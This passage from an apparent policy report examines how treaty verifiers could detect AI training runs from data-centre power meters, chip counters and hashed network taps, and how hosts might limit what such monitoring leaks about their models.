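apparent frequency = |f − n × sampling rate|

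where n is the whole number that gives the smallest result. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a 0.9 Hz cadence sampled once a second, which appears as a 0.1 Hz cycle. Engineers call this folding, or aliasing, and the folded swing is as large as the original.

The verifier could not immediately tell this cadence from one of 1.1 Hz, which also folds to 0.1 Hz. But it could tell them apart by reading the meter less often. With a reading every 1.25 seconds, the 0.9 Hz cadence would still appear at 0.1 Hz, while the 1.1 Hz one would appear at 0.3 Hz.

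Kimpson recorded an H200's supply current about 200,000 times a second without an anti-alias filter, which would have removed patterns too fast for that sampling rate before they folded into the recording. During training, the folded patterns added at most 0.32 percent to the recording's variance, but while the chip was idle, they could be up to 13 times as strong as the genuine patterns they mixed with.

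The power sensors built into GPUs also leave gaps in their measurements. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external measuring tool, NVIDIA's sensors provide about ten new values a second. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested 70 GPUs, found that each value on an A100 averages power over only 25 milliseconds. At ten readings a second, such a sensor would miss three quarters of the time, and an 11 Hz pattern in power use would appear as a 1 Hz pattern with 88 percent of its original swing.

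An H100 can report its power as a 25-millisecond average or a one-second average. With one reading a second, the shorter average would preserve nearly all of a 0.9 Hz swing, and the longer one would preserve 11 percent of it. A treaty that specified only "one reading a second" would not settle which average to use.

Very slow sampling destroys the rhythm because real iterations vary in length. If each one varies independently by 10 percent, as in Ko and Zhu's model, a 1 Hz rhythm spreads over a band about 0.06 Hz wide. Readings taken every 20 seconds can show only frequencies up to 0.025 Hz, so the folded rhythm would fill that whole range and look like noise.

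But those readings would still show how far power falls while the chips communicate and what share of each iteration that communication takes, both of which a 20-second average would hide. In the example above, about 70 percent of the readings would be near 100 megawatts and 30 percent near 60. From these levels and proportions, the verifier would learn something about how well the host's software works.

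Gaps between readings can also mislead the verifier. If the cadence were exactly 1 Hz and the meter took one instantaneous reading a second, every reading might fall in the high-power phase, and the verifier would then overestimate the site's energy use by 14 percent. A sensible rule for both sides would require each reading to average over the whole interval since the last one.

### The slowest meter that can find a training run

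Kimpson and colleagues tested how coarse a facility meter could be before their cadence detector stopped working. They simulated 200 five-minute traces with a main training run and 200 without. They repeated the test for sampling rates from 20 to 0.5 Hz and averaging windows from zero to two seconds, allowing a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Meter setting | Share of training runs found |
|---|---|
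| 2, 5, 10 or 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly all |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33 percent |
| 1 reading every two seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94 percent |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32 percent |

The meter must therefore take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter must also not suppress the cadence. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed 90 to 100 percent of the signal around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the detector found only 45 to 63 percent of runs.

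The two-readings rule depends on folding. A 2 Hz meter can properly record only cadences below 1 Hz, and half of the simulated range is above that. The detector found the faster runs because their folded cycles fell within the range it searched. Kimpson and colleagues say that with a sharp anti-alias filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full search range.

The drop to 33 percent at 1 Hz probably overstates how much slower sampling protects a host, because the detector ignores everything below 0.3 Hz. When a meter samples once a second, cadences between 0.7 and 1.3 Hz appear below 0.3 Hz. These make up 60 percent of the simulated range, so the detector probably missed many runs whose cycle was still in the readings. A detector that also searched lower frequencies might find some of them. Averaging over a one-second window, by contrast, removes much of the cycle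 from the readings.

### Detecting training once a second

Rahman and Tajdari report much better results with one reading a second, but they used nine counters inside each chip. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine NVIDIA GPU models, using machines with up to eight GPUs. They cut the readings into 30-second windows and trained a classifier to detect whether each window contained training. The classifier was right 98.21 percent of the time, with a spread of 0.84 percentage points between rounds of testing. No run contributed windows to both the training data and the test data.

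Gargiulo and Kulp incorrectly present the 98.21 percent as the average for types of disguised training that were new to the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's average for those is 95.2 percent. Rahman and Tajdari themselves introduce the 98.21 percent as a result for undisguised work, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, and 421 of the 1,404 were disguised. The most relevant figure for a compliant host is probably 97.6 percent, the average accuracy on ordinary workloads left out of the classifier's training data.

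The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of windows in which no training took place. At that rate, a chip that never ran training would produce about 88 false alarms a day across 2,880 separate windows, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many windows or chips. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test servers handling many users at once, which is what most inference sites run.

Longer windows barely improved accuracy, which was 98.15 percent with 5 seconds of readings and between 98.2 and 99.0 percent with 15 seconds to two minutes. The researchers did not compare different sampling rates, so it is unclear whether one reading every 10 seconds would be enough.

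This classifier can work at a sampling rate too slow for the facility detector because it uses more information than the cadence in a facility-wide total. It uses how busy each chip is, how its memory fills up and how its power varies from second to second. It may not need to detect the cadence at all. On the H100s, for example, the power readings were probably one-second averages, since that is the sensor's normal setting.

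All of this comes from individual chips, which is a drawback for the host. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who identified published models from a chip's power and temperature, wanted to read the sensors once a second but read them seven times a second because they could not go slower. They told the models apart largely by how much power each drew and how fast it warmed the chip, and averaging would not remove either difference.

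A detector built to separate training from inference can also reveal what kind of model the host is training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* fitted such a detector only to power readings from training Llama models on one GPU. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, scored similarly to the Llama runs. Training BERT, an older language model, gave a borderline score, and training an image network gave a clearly different one.

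Some of the detail may be unnecessary for classifying the work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier first uses the absolute levels of memory and power to decide whether the work is AI. It then separates training from inference using only how the readings change over time. At a site that does nothing but AI, a host could therefore reasonably ask to withhold the amount of memory in use, which would otherwise reveal an upper limit on the model's size.

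An external meter could replace the chip's power counter, but not the other eight counters. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power counter with a smart plug that measured the whole machine's power once a second. During ordinary workloads, each extra watt the GPU drew added about 0.97 watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 watts.

### Merging machines behind one meter

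Combining more equipment into one power reading hides different information than averaging over time does. If one training job fills a site, a rack meter hides which chip in the rack is slow or faulty. A hall meter also hides differences between racks, which may hold different parts of the model, and a site meter also hides differences between halls. All three meters still show the job's cadence, start and end, long pauses and energy use, because every rack follows the same schedule. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), on the design of AI data centers and power grids, explains that the same synchronized step in power appears at the distribution units inside the building, at the substation and at the grid connection.

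Merging also filters out fast changes because the meter moves to the grid side of the servers' power supplies. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how engineers model these sites, reports that a GPU can change its power within microseconds, but that facility-level changes take at least about 50 milliseconds. Some fast patterns at a site don't come from computing. The review describes how backup power supplies at one facility caused an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in an area of the United States with many data centers. Allowing 100 readings a second at the grid connection instead of 20 therefore reveals little more about a host's models, but either rate exposes the cadence.

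If the site runs several jobs, each job's power swings are a smaller fraction of the combined reading. A job that uses 10 percent of the power and drops by 30 percent in each iteration moves the total by only 3 percent. Its cycle can still stand out if no other job has the same cadence. With each cadence spread over about 0.06 Hz, around sixteen would fit between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz without overlapping. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the detector found the main training run every time, even when the run used only 20 percent of the computing power.

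Merging hides each job's energy use better than it hides each job's rhythm. Ten merged jobs may still produce ten recognizable rhythms, but only their total energy is visible, and the verifier needs each job's share to estimate algorithmic efficiency. Hiding those shares also makes a treaty that limits individual runs harder to check.

Electricity companies may need fast readings from large sites anyway. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes a rule from Southern Company, an American utility, that limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz and to 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz. The utility checks this in steps of 0.1 Hz, so its data could show the cadence of a site's power swings to roughly that precision. A rival would need access to that data to benefit.

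### Rounding and noise

A meter could also round its readings, but whether this hides a swing depends partly on where the load falls relative to the rounding steps. If a meter rounds to the nearest 10 megawatts, a site that alternates between 96 and 104 megawatts would always read as 100, so its cycle would disappear. If the same site drew 4 megawatts less, it would alternate between 92 and 100, and the meter would show 90 and 100, which exaggerates the swing. Small random changes in the load also weaken the protection, because they push some readings across the boundary between two steps, and the verifier can use the proportion that cross to estimate the true value.

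Rounding works better when readings are infrequent. A 100-megawatt site can use up to 72 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. If the meter reported each month's use to the nearest tenth of that maximum, there would be 11 possible readings. Each would carry at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits, for a total of at most about 42 bits a year. The rounding error would be at most 3.6 gigawatt-hours a month, or 5 percent of the maximum, which is small compared with the uncertainty in converting energy to compute.

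Random noise is a common defense against power attacks. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, reports proposals to inject it into the power readings of cloud GPUs, and to limit how often users can take those readings. But a verifier can average such noise away:

error in the average = noise in one reading ÷ √(number of readings)

Suppose a 10 Hz meter adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, as large as the whole training swing in the earlier example of a 35-megawatt job. Averaged over a day's 864,000 readings, the error in power would be about 11 kilowatts, so noise of this kind would leave the energy total almost unchanged.

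The noise would not hide the cadence for long either. A 10-megawatt swing rises and falls by 5 megawatts around its average, and with 16 seconds of readings, the noise would cause an error of only about 1.1 megawatts in that 5-megawatt figure. Irregular iterations would blur the result somewhat, but the verifier would have thousands of 16-second stretches every day. In Kimpson and colleagues' main simulations, the meter noise is about 0.5 percent of the average reading. Their figures imply that the noise would have to be about a hundred times larger to match the fluctuations of the inference load in the range the detector searches.

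A host could ask for noise that doesn't average out, such as a secret error of up to 10 percent that stays the same for a year. This would hide the true level of power use, but every energy total would be wrong by the same percentage, and the verifier could not correct it by waiting. The readings would still show how often power rises and falls, because multiplying them all by, say, 1.1 does not change their timing. Kimpson and colleagues ignore meter noise in their study of covert compute because they assume it averages to zero over time, so a constant error would add to the uncertainty they calculate.

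### From ten million readings a second to one a month

The table compares what readings at different intervals reveal and what a verifier can check with them. Readings taken once a minute or less often are averages over the whole interval.

| Readings | Where | What the verifier could infer | What the verifier could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million a second | Board | Phases of training; probably layer types and sizes for familiar designs | Whether a chip is training, serving a model or doing other work |
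| 200,000 a second | Board | Much the same | Whether a chip's work matches recordings of declared work |
| 10 a second | Rack or site | Cadence, changes in batch size, checkpoints, interruptions | Whether a large synchronized training run is under way |
| 2 a second, averaged over at most 0.5 seconds | Rack or site | The same, but with two possible values for the cadence | The same; this is the minimum for reliable detection in simulations |
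| 1 a second | Nine counters in each chip | Limit on model size, load on each chip, possibly the identity of a known model | Whether a chip is training |
| 1 a second | Site power | Slow cadences, and fast ones if the meter does not average; checkpoints | Whether a run is under way, but with about two thirds of runs missed in simulations |
| 1 a minute | Site | Longer checkpoints, most interruptions, start and end of runs | Roughly how many chips were busy, and when |
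| 1 every 15 or 30 minutes | Site | Long outages, start and end of runs, daily changes in demand | Roughly how many chip-hours the site used |
| 1 a day | Site | Start and end of large runs to within a day | Whether a site has stopped large-scale work; total energy |
| 1 a month | Site | Average use and a rough compute total | Whether total compute is well below or well above a limit |

Household meters already send readings every 15 minutes in Texas and every 30 minutes in the United Kingdom, according to *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (2017).

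### Limits on total compute

Coarse meter readings suit a treaty that limits a site's total compute. The verifier needs the total energy used, which averaging doesn't change, and the host can keep its cadence, checkpoints and interruptions hidden. Reading the same meter ten times a second would hardly improve the verifier's estimate of compute.

A limit on each training run is harder to check with monthly readings, since a run can start or end mid-month. The meter could instead report one total for each run, covering the period between its declared start and end. The verifier would get the figure it needs and learn no dates beyond those already declared. The host would still reveal its compute total, and with it a rough estimate of its algorithmic efficiency.

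### Detecting training without exposing the cadence

If the verifier has to find training from site power, its interests conflict with the host's, because the detector works by following the cadence, which also reveals the iteration time. Even the slowest reliable meter gives the host very little protection. At exactly two readings a second, a cadence of 0.7 Hz looks nearly the same as one of 1.3 Hz, so the verifier would have two possible iteration times instead of one. That hides about one bit of information, which the verifier could recover by slightly changing the interval between readings.

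The conflict does not arise at sites where a treaty allows only inference, because a compliant host has no training cadence there to expose. A fast meter on such a site would mostly record changes in user demand. The parties could therefore put fast meters on sites declared as inference-only and collect only energy totals from sites with declared training runs. The host would have to keep training and inference at separate sites, which could leave chips idle that it would otherwise switch between the two as demand changed.

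Sites with mixed uses remain a problem. A treaty might allow fine-tuning or small training runs alongside inference, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that their detector would find those permitted runs too. The verifier would then want to know how large each run was and whether the host had declared it, so the host might have to reveal the schedule and size of permitted work.

Chip counters could detect training at a mixed site without a fast power trace. But they would expose each chip's activity, and the verifier could trust them only if the chips had tamper-resistant hardware. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose sending puzzles to a GPU and timing the answers, which take longer when the chip is busy. This needs no power trace and reveals little about the model. But it mainly measures how heavily the host is using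 a chip, so it would help more with counting chip-hours than with telling a permitted job from a forbidden one.

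## Smoothing the load and releasing only test results

A host that must accept a fast meter can reduce leakage by leveling its power draw before the meter measures it. The parties could also keep the full readings in a sealed system that gives the verifier only a test result.

### Leveling the load to protect the grid

Operators already want to level their load for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Jensen and colleagues write that the risk of grid damage and blackouts from training has become a major obstacle to building new data centers.

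Capacitors inside the servers already absorb the fastest swings, but slower swings need other measures. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, describes NVIDIA firmware that limits how fast power rises when a job starts, and a "power burner" mode that lets it fall gradually when the job ends. These features would make the start and end of a training run look more gradual in a power trace but would hardly change their dates.

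To hide the training cycle, a battery has to charge and discharge once per iteration. In the earlier example of a site that alternates between 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and 60 megawatts for 0.3 seconds, a battery could hold the draw at the 88-megawatt average by supplying 12 megawatts in the high phase and absorbing 28 in the low phase. Each cycle moves only 2.3 kilowatt-hours, less than many home batteries hold. But the power electronics must handle 28 megawatts, and the battery goes through 86,400 cycles a day. If it loses 10 percent of the energy each cycle, it wastes about 0.84 megawatts, or 1 percent of the site's power.

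The battery must also react quickly. If it copies the swing perfectly but t seconds late, then

share of the swing left = 2 × |sin(πft)|

where f is the cadence. At 1 Hz, a delay of 50 milliseconds leaves 31 percent of the swing, and leaving only 1 percent requires a delay of at most 1.6 milliseconds. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), which studies site batteries, calls them promising but says that designing controls for high-performance smoothing remains an open challenge.

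Jensen and colleagues put the battery in the rack instead. Their prototype, EasyRider, turns large swings into gradual changes that stay within the grid's limits. It needs no changes to software or GPU firmware, though its own software has to keep the battery charged enough for the next swing.

Ardestani and colleagues smoothed the load at Meta with dummy work, which needs no battery. Their software runs it on each GPU alongside the training job, drawing up to nearly 800 watts. The software times its own instructions and backs off when they slow down, because a slowdown means that training needs the chip. The team considered starting the dummy work only when power dropped, but that would have required major changes to the training software, and their power monitoring was too slow to trigger it. Running it continuously reduced performance by less than 3 percent.

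The larger drawback may be the extra electricity. Filling the gaps in the example would hold the site at 100 megawatts, which takes 14 percent more energy than training alone. A verifier that attributed all of that energy to training would overestimate the host's training compute by the same percentage. The host would also have to declare the filler operations, because the chips really perform them.

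### How much smoothing hides the cadence

A load can be smooth enough for the grid and still expose the cadence. Southern Company's rule, for instance, allows a facility to swing by 10 megawatts at these frequencies. The site in the example could comply by removing three quarters of its 40-megawatt swing, and the remaining 10 megawatts would be easy to measure. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, equipment that removed half of the signal near the cadence lowered the detection rate by at most 2 percentage points.

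Even removing 99 percent of the variation might not hide the cycle, which would still rise and fall by about 200 kilowatts around the average. If each reading from a 10 Hz meter has a random error of 0.5 percent, or 440 kilowatts, 16 seconds of readings would reduce the error in that 200-kilowatt figure to about 50 kilowatts. The verifier could still find the cycle, provided nothing else at the site varied at the same rate.

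Filler calculations may not hide the cycle completely either. Ardestani and colleagues don't say how small a swing they could have detected with their software running, and their monitoring reads equipment at most once every one to three seconds. The filler's 800 watts is below the 1,020-watt limit at which Meta ran its GPUs, so a small step in power might remain in each iteration. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, raising power during the communication phase never prevented the detector from finding a run.

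Kimpson and colleagues accept that a large enough battery would erase the signal. A verifier with a legitimate reason to look for training would then also find nothing, even if the host had installed the battery only to satisfy its electric utility. Only a limit on total energy avoids this conflict, because a battery barely changes the total.

### Moving the meter behind the battery

Kimpson and colleagues propose countering this smoothing with a meter between the battery and the chips, where the load is still uneven. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in rhythm with the training to level the load.

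Either meter lets the verifier see everything the smoothing had hidden, including the iteration time and changes in batch size. If one battery serves the whole site, the host is no worse off than it was without the battery. It could be much worse off with batteries in the racks, because each rack would need its own meter. Meta's racks hold 36 GPUs each, so its 83,000 GPUs would need about 2,300 meters instead of one. Those meters would show differences between racks. They would also be closer to the chips, with less equipment in between to filter out fast patterns, so a strict limit on the sampling rate would matter more.

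| Smoothing method | Stage of development | Main cost to the host | Meter position that restores the cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site battery | Proposed; controls still an open problem | Power electronics, wear and lost energy | Between the battery and the chips, or on the battery |
| Rack battery | Prototype by Jensen and colleagues | A battery in every rack | Inside each rack |
| Filler calculations | Used by Meta on a large training cluster | Under 3 percent of performance, plus electricity | None, if the filler levels the load completely |

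Moving the meter doesn't help when the host runs filler calculations, because the chips themselves then draw steady power. A fast probe on a chip's power supply might pick up finer detail that distinguishes filler from training, but this is conjecture, and such a probe exposes the host more than any other instrument.

### Committing to records without showing them

The verifier could learn less from a revealing meter if it never received the readings. Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster works this way, and two newer designs might let rivals build such a cluster without having to trust the same chip.

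Cankaya and colleagues start with the network. Their taps sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world and compute a hash of each group of data packets. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The host keeps the data but cannot alter it later without being detected, because it would no longer match the hashes.

The host has to be sure that the verifier's tap sends nothing but the hashes. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fiber, gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. The host computes the same hashes from its own data and compares them with that copy. It also controls a device that changes the timing of the hashes before they leave, so the tap can't signal by sending some early and others late.

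A hash doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who guesses the data exactly can confirm the guess by hashing it. Short, predictable messages would be vulnerable to this. Hashing many packets together, or adding a secret random number to each group, would make guessing impractical.

The verifier later picks some hashes at random and asks the host to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If a fraction p of the records is false, then

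chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where k is the number of records checked. Checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1 percent of them, however large the site is. The rest of the data never has to enter the facility.

### Recomputing the sample

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya for MIRI, describes what would happen inside such a facility. At least three small computer clusters sit in the host's data center, connected to the outside only by the controlled links. The host trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster receives the same data, checks it against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the computation followed the rules. A result leaves only if the clusters agree, and it can be as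 short as a list of the hashes they checked.

Repeating the work of a large model takes powerful chips that a cluster's owner may not trust. Cankaya would give those chips the inputs but not the host's claimed output. A small, simple computer that the owner does trust would then compare the chips' output with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't fake a match without access to the claimed output.

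Arms control has precedents. Systems called CIVET and TRIS analyze radiation readings from nuclear warheads without showing the readings to inspectors, and CIVET reports only whether the object passed. But Cankaya notes that after three decades of work, researchers have not built electronics for this purpose that both sides trust, except for extremely minimal chips. His design avoids the problem by comparing results from separately trusted computers.

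A commercial alternative is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and issues a signed statement of the software it loaded. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that companies already sell products that use this technology, which could make it quicker to adopt. She thinks its biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. Rival states would both have to trust the chip's maker, and a hidden flaw could expose everything inside the protected area.

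Recomputation also puts far more valuable secrets at risk than a power meter does. To repeat a computation exactly, the clusters need the model's weights, the way the host divides the model among chips, its software versions and its batch sizes. The verifier would control the computers that handle all of this. Cankaya says even a single-digit number of leaked bits could matter there. A host might reasonably prefer exposing its cadence to a slow meter over bringing its weights into such a facility.

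### How much a test result can give away

The same arrangement could work for a power meter. The meter would send the verifier hashes of its readings, and the sealed computers would run Kimpson and colleagues' cadence detector on the readings themselves. The most the verifier could learn is

bits released ≤ number of answers × log₂(possible results per answer)

A test that gives one yes-or-no answer every five minutes releases at most 25,920 bits, or about 3 kilobytes, over 90 days. A 10 Hz meter that uses two bytes per reading would produce 156 megabytes in that time, 48,000 times as much.

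Most of the answers would carry much less than a bit. If a site never trains and the detector raises false alarms in 1 percent of windows, the 25,920 answers would contain about 2,100 bits of information, nearly all of it about which windows had false alarms. But if the site has a declared training run, the answers would switch from "no" to "yes" when the run started and back during long interruptions, so the verifier would learn the run's schedule to within about five minutes.

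Answering less often would hide the schedule better. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that combines many five-minute windows into one decision about a site. It raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, compared with about 3 a day when every window counts separately. One answer a day would release at most 90 bits in 90 days. A single answer for the whole period would leak nothing if it gave only the compliance result.

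### Questions that add up

A few bits can still reveal an important secret if the verifier chooses the questions. If it may ask whether a model has more than some number of parameters, and may pick a new number each time, each answer can halve the remaining range. Ten questions could find any size between 10 billion and 10 trillion parameters to within about 1 percent. At one question every five minutes, this would take less than an hour.

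Limiting the number of questions therefore protects the host only if the treaty also limits what the verifier can ask. The treaty could contain a fixed list of allowed questions, such as whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, with a threshold that neither side can change alone. To enforce this, Cankaya suggests that the small trusted computers run only programs that both sides have signed.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a more flexible system in which a language model inspects private files and answers true-or-false questions about them. The host can ask to approve each question first. But a series of reasonable questions can reveal more than any one of them, so the host would have to consider each new question together with all the earlier answers. As Cankaya notes, the system can also return "unsure" or "error". With four possible results, each answer can carry up to 2 bits instead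 of 1.

Fixed questions make the treaty less adaptable. Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to search old records with new software, so that a host can't anticipate every future test. But this also means that no one knows at signing what a compliant host's records may later reveal. Requiring both signatures would protect the host but also let it veto tests the verifier needs.

Even a fixed question can reveal too much if the verifier chooses which records to ask it about. For example, the verifier could build a calendar of the host's training runs by asking whether each hour's records contain training. The parties could instead choose records at random, using a method from elsewhere in Cankaya and colleagues' design. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and combining them gives a random value that neither side controls.

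Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what any one record reveals, does little to protect a host's main secrets. Suppose the noise makes the system give the wrong answer a quarter of the time. This limits the leakage from one answer (ε = ln 3, or about 1.1), but the system would report a violation for a compliant host one time in four. If the verifier could repeat the test with fresh noise each time, the majority of 15 answers would be right about 98 percent of the time.

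The method works better for protecting users. If the system reports how many of 32,000 sampled conversations broke a rule, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hides whether any one conversation was among them (ε = 1). A violation rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 32 cases, so the verifier could still detect it. But this noise can't hide a model's size, because size affects every record.

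### Volumes, timing and alarms

The hashes would reveal how much traffic a site handles. If each one covers a megabyte, a verifier that receives 1,000 a second knows the site is moving a gigabyte a second. It could estimate from outgoing traffic how many tokens the host serves. The host could hide this by sending hashes at a constant rate and filling quiet periods with hashes of dummy data, which the facility would have to recognize as dummies. Cankaya also lets the host label groups of hashes, for example as answers to users or file transfers. The labels would help the verifier choose records but would reveal how the host uses the site.

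Cankaya warns that a failed check doesn't reveal its cause, which could be a violation, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating failed checks, and each step could require even a compliant host to disclose more information.

Someone who controlled one of the computers could also cause failures on purpose as a signal. Cankaya counts one bit per failure and proposes a limit on how many failures the parties tolerate. But which checks fail also carries information. Five failures among 25,920 checks could encode about 66 bits, more than enough to convey a model's size. If the system reported only the number of failures at the end of the 90 days, and never more than five, the report could encode at most 2.6 bits, but the parties would have to wait until then to investigate.

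### The parts that don't exist yet

Nobody has built either system in full. Cankaya and colleagues say their tap still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their draft leaves open how to install the clusters securely, how to power them without creating another side channel, and how much leakage from technical failures the parties should accept.

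Exact recomputation is also at an early stage. Cankaya has a proof of concept for a 4-billion-parameter language model, but it runs slowly. Training is harder to check than inference because most of its traffic stays inside the data center, where taps at the boundary don't reach. Checking it would require a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster links between accelerators. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work reliably at those speeds.

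Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed clusters. The host would prove that it ran a computation correctly without letting any verifier's computer handle its data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,200 checks would take about 30 days on one A100, or about a day on 30 A100s. But the standard systems hide only the weights and require the host to publish the architecture, including the number of layers and attention heads. A slow power meter probably wouldn't reveal those details. Researchers have built proofs that hide the architecture too, but for image networks rather than language models.
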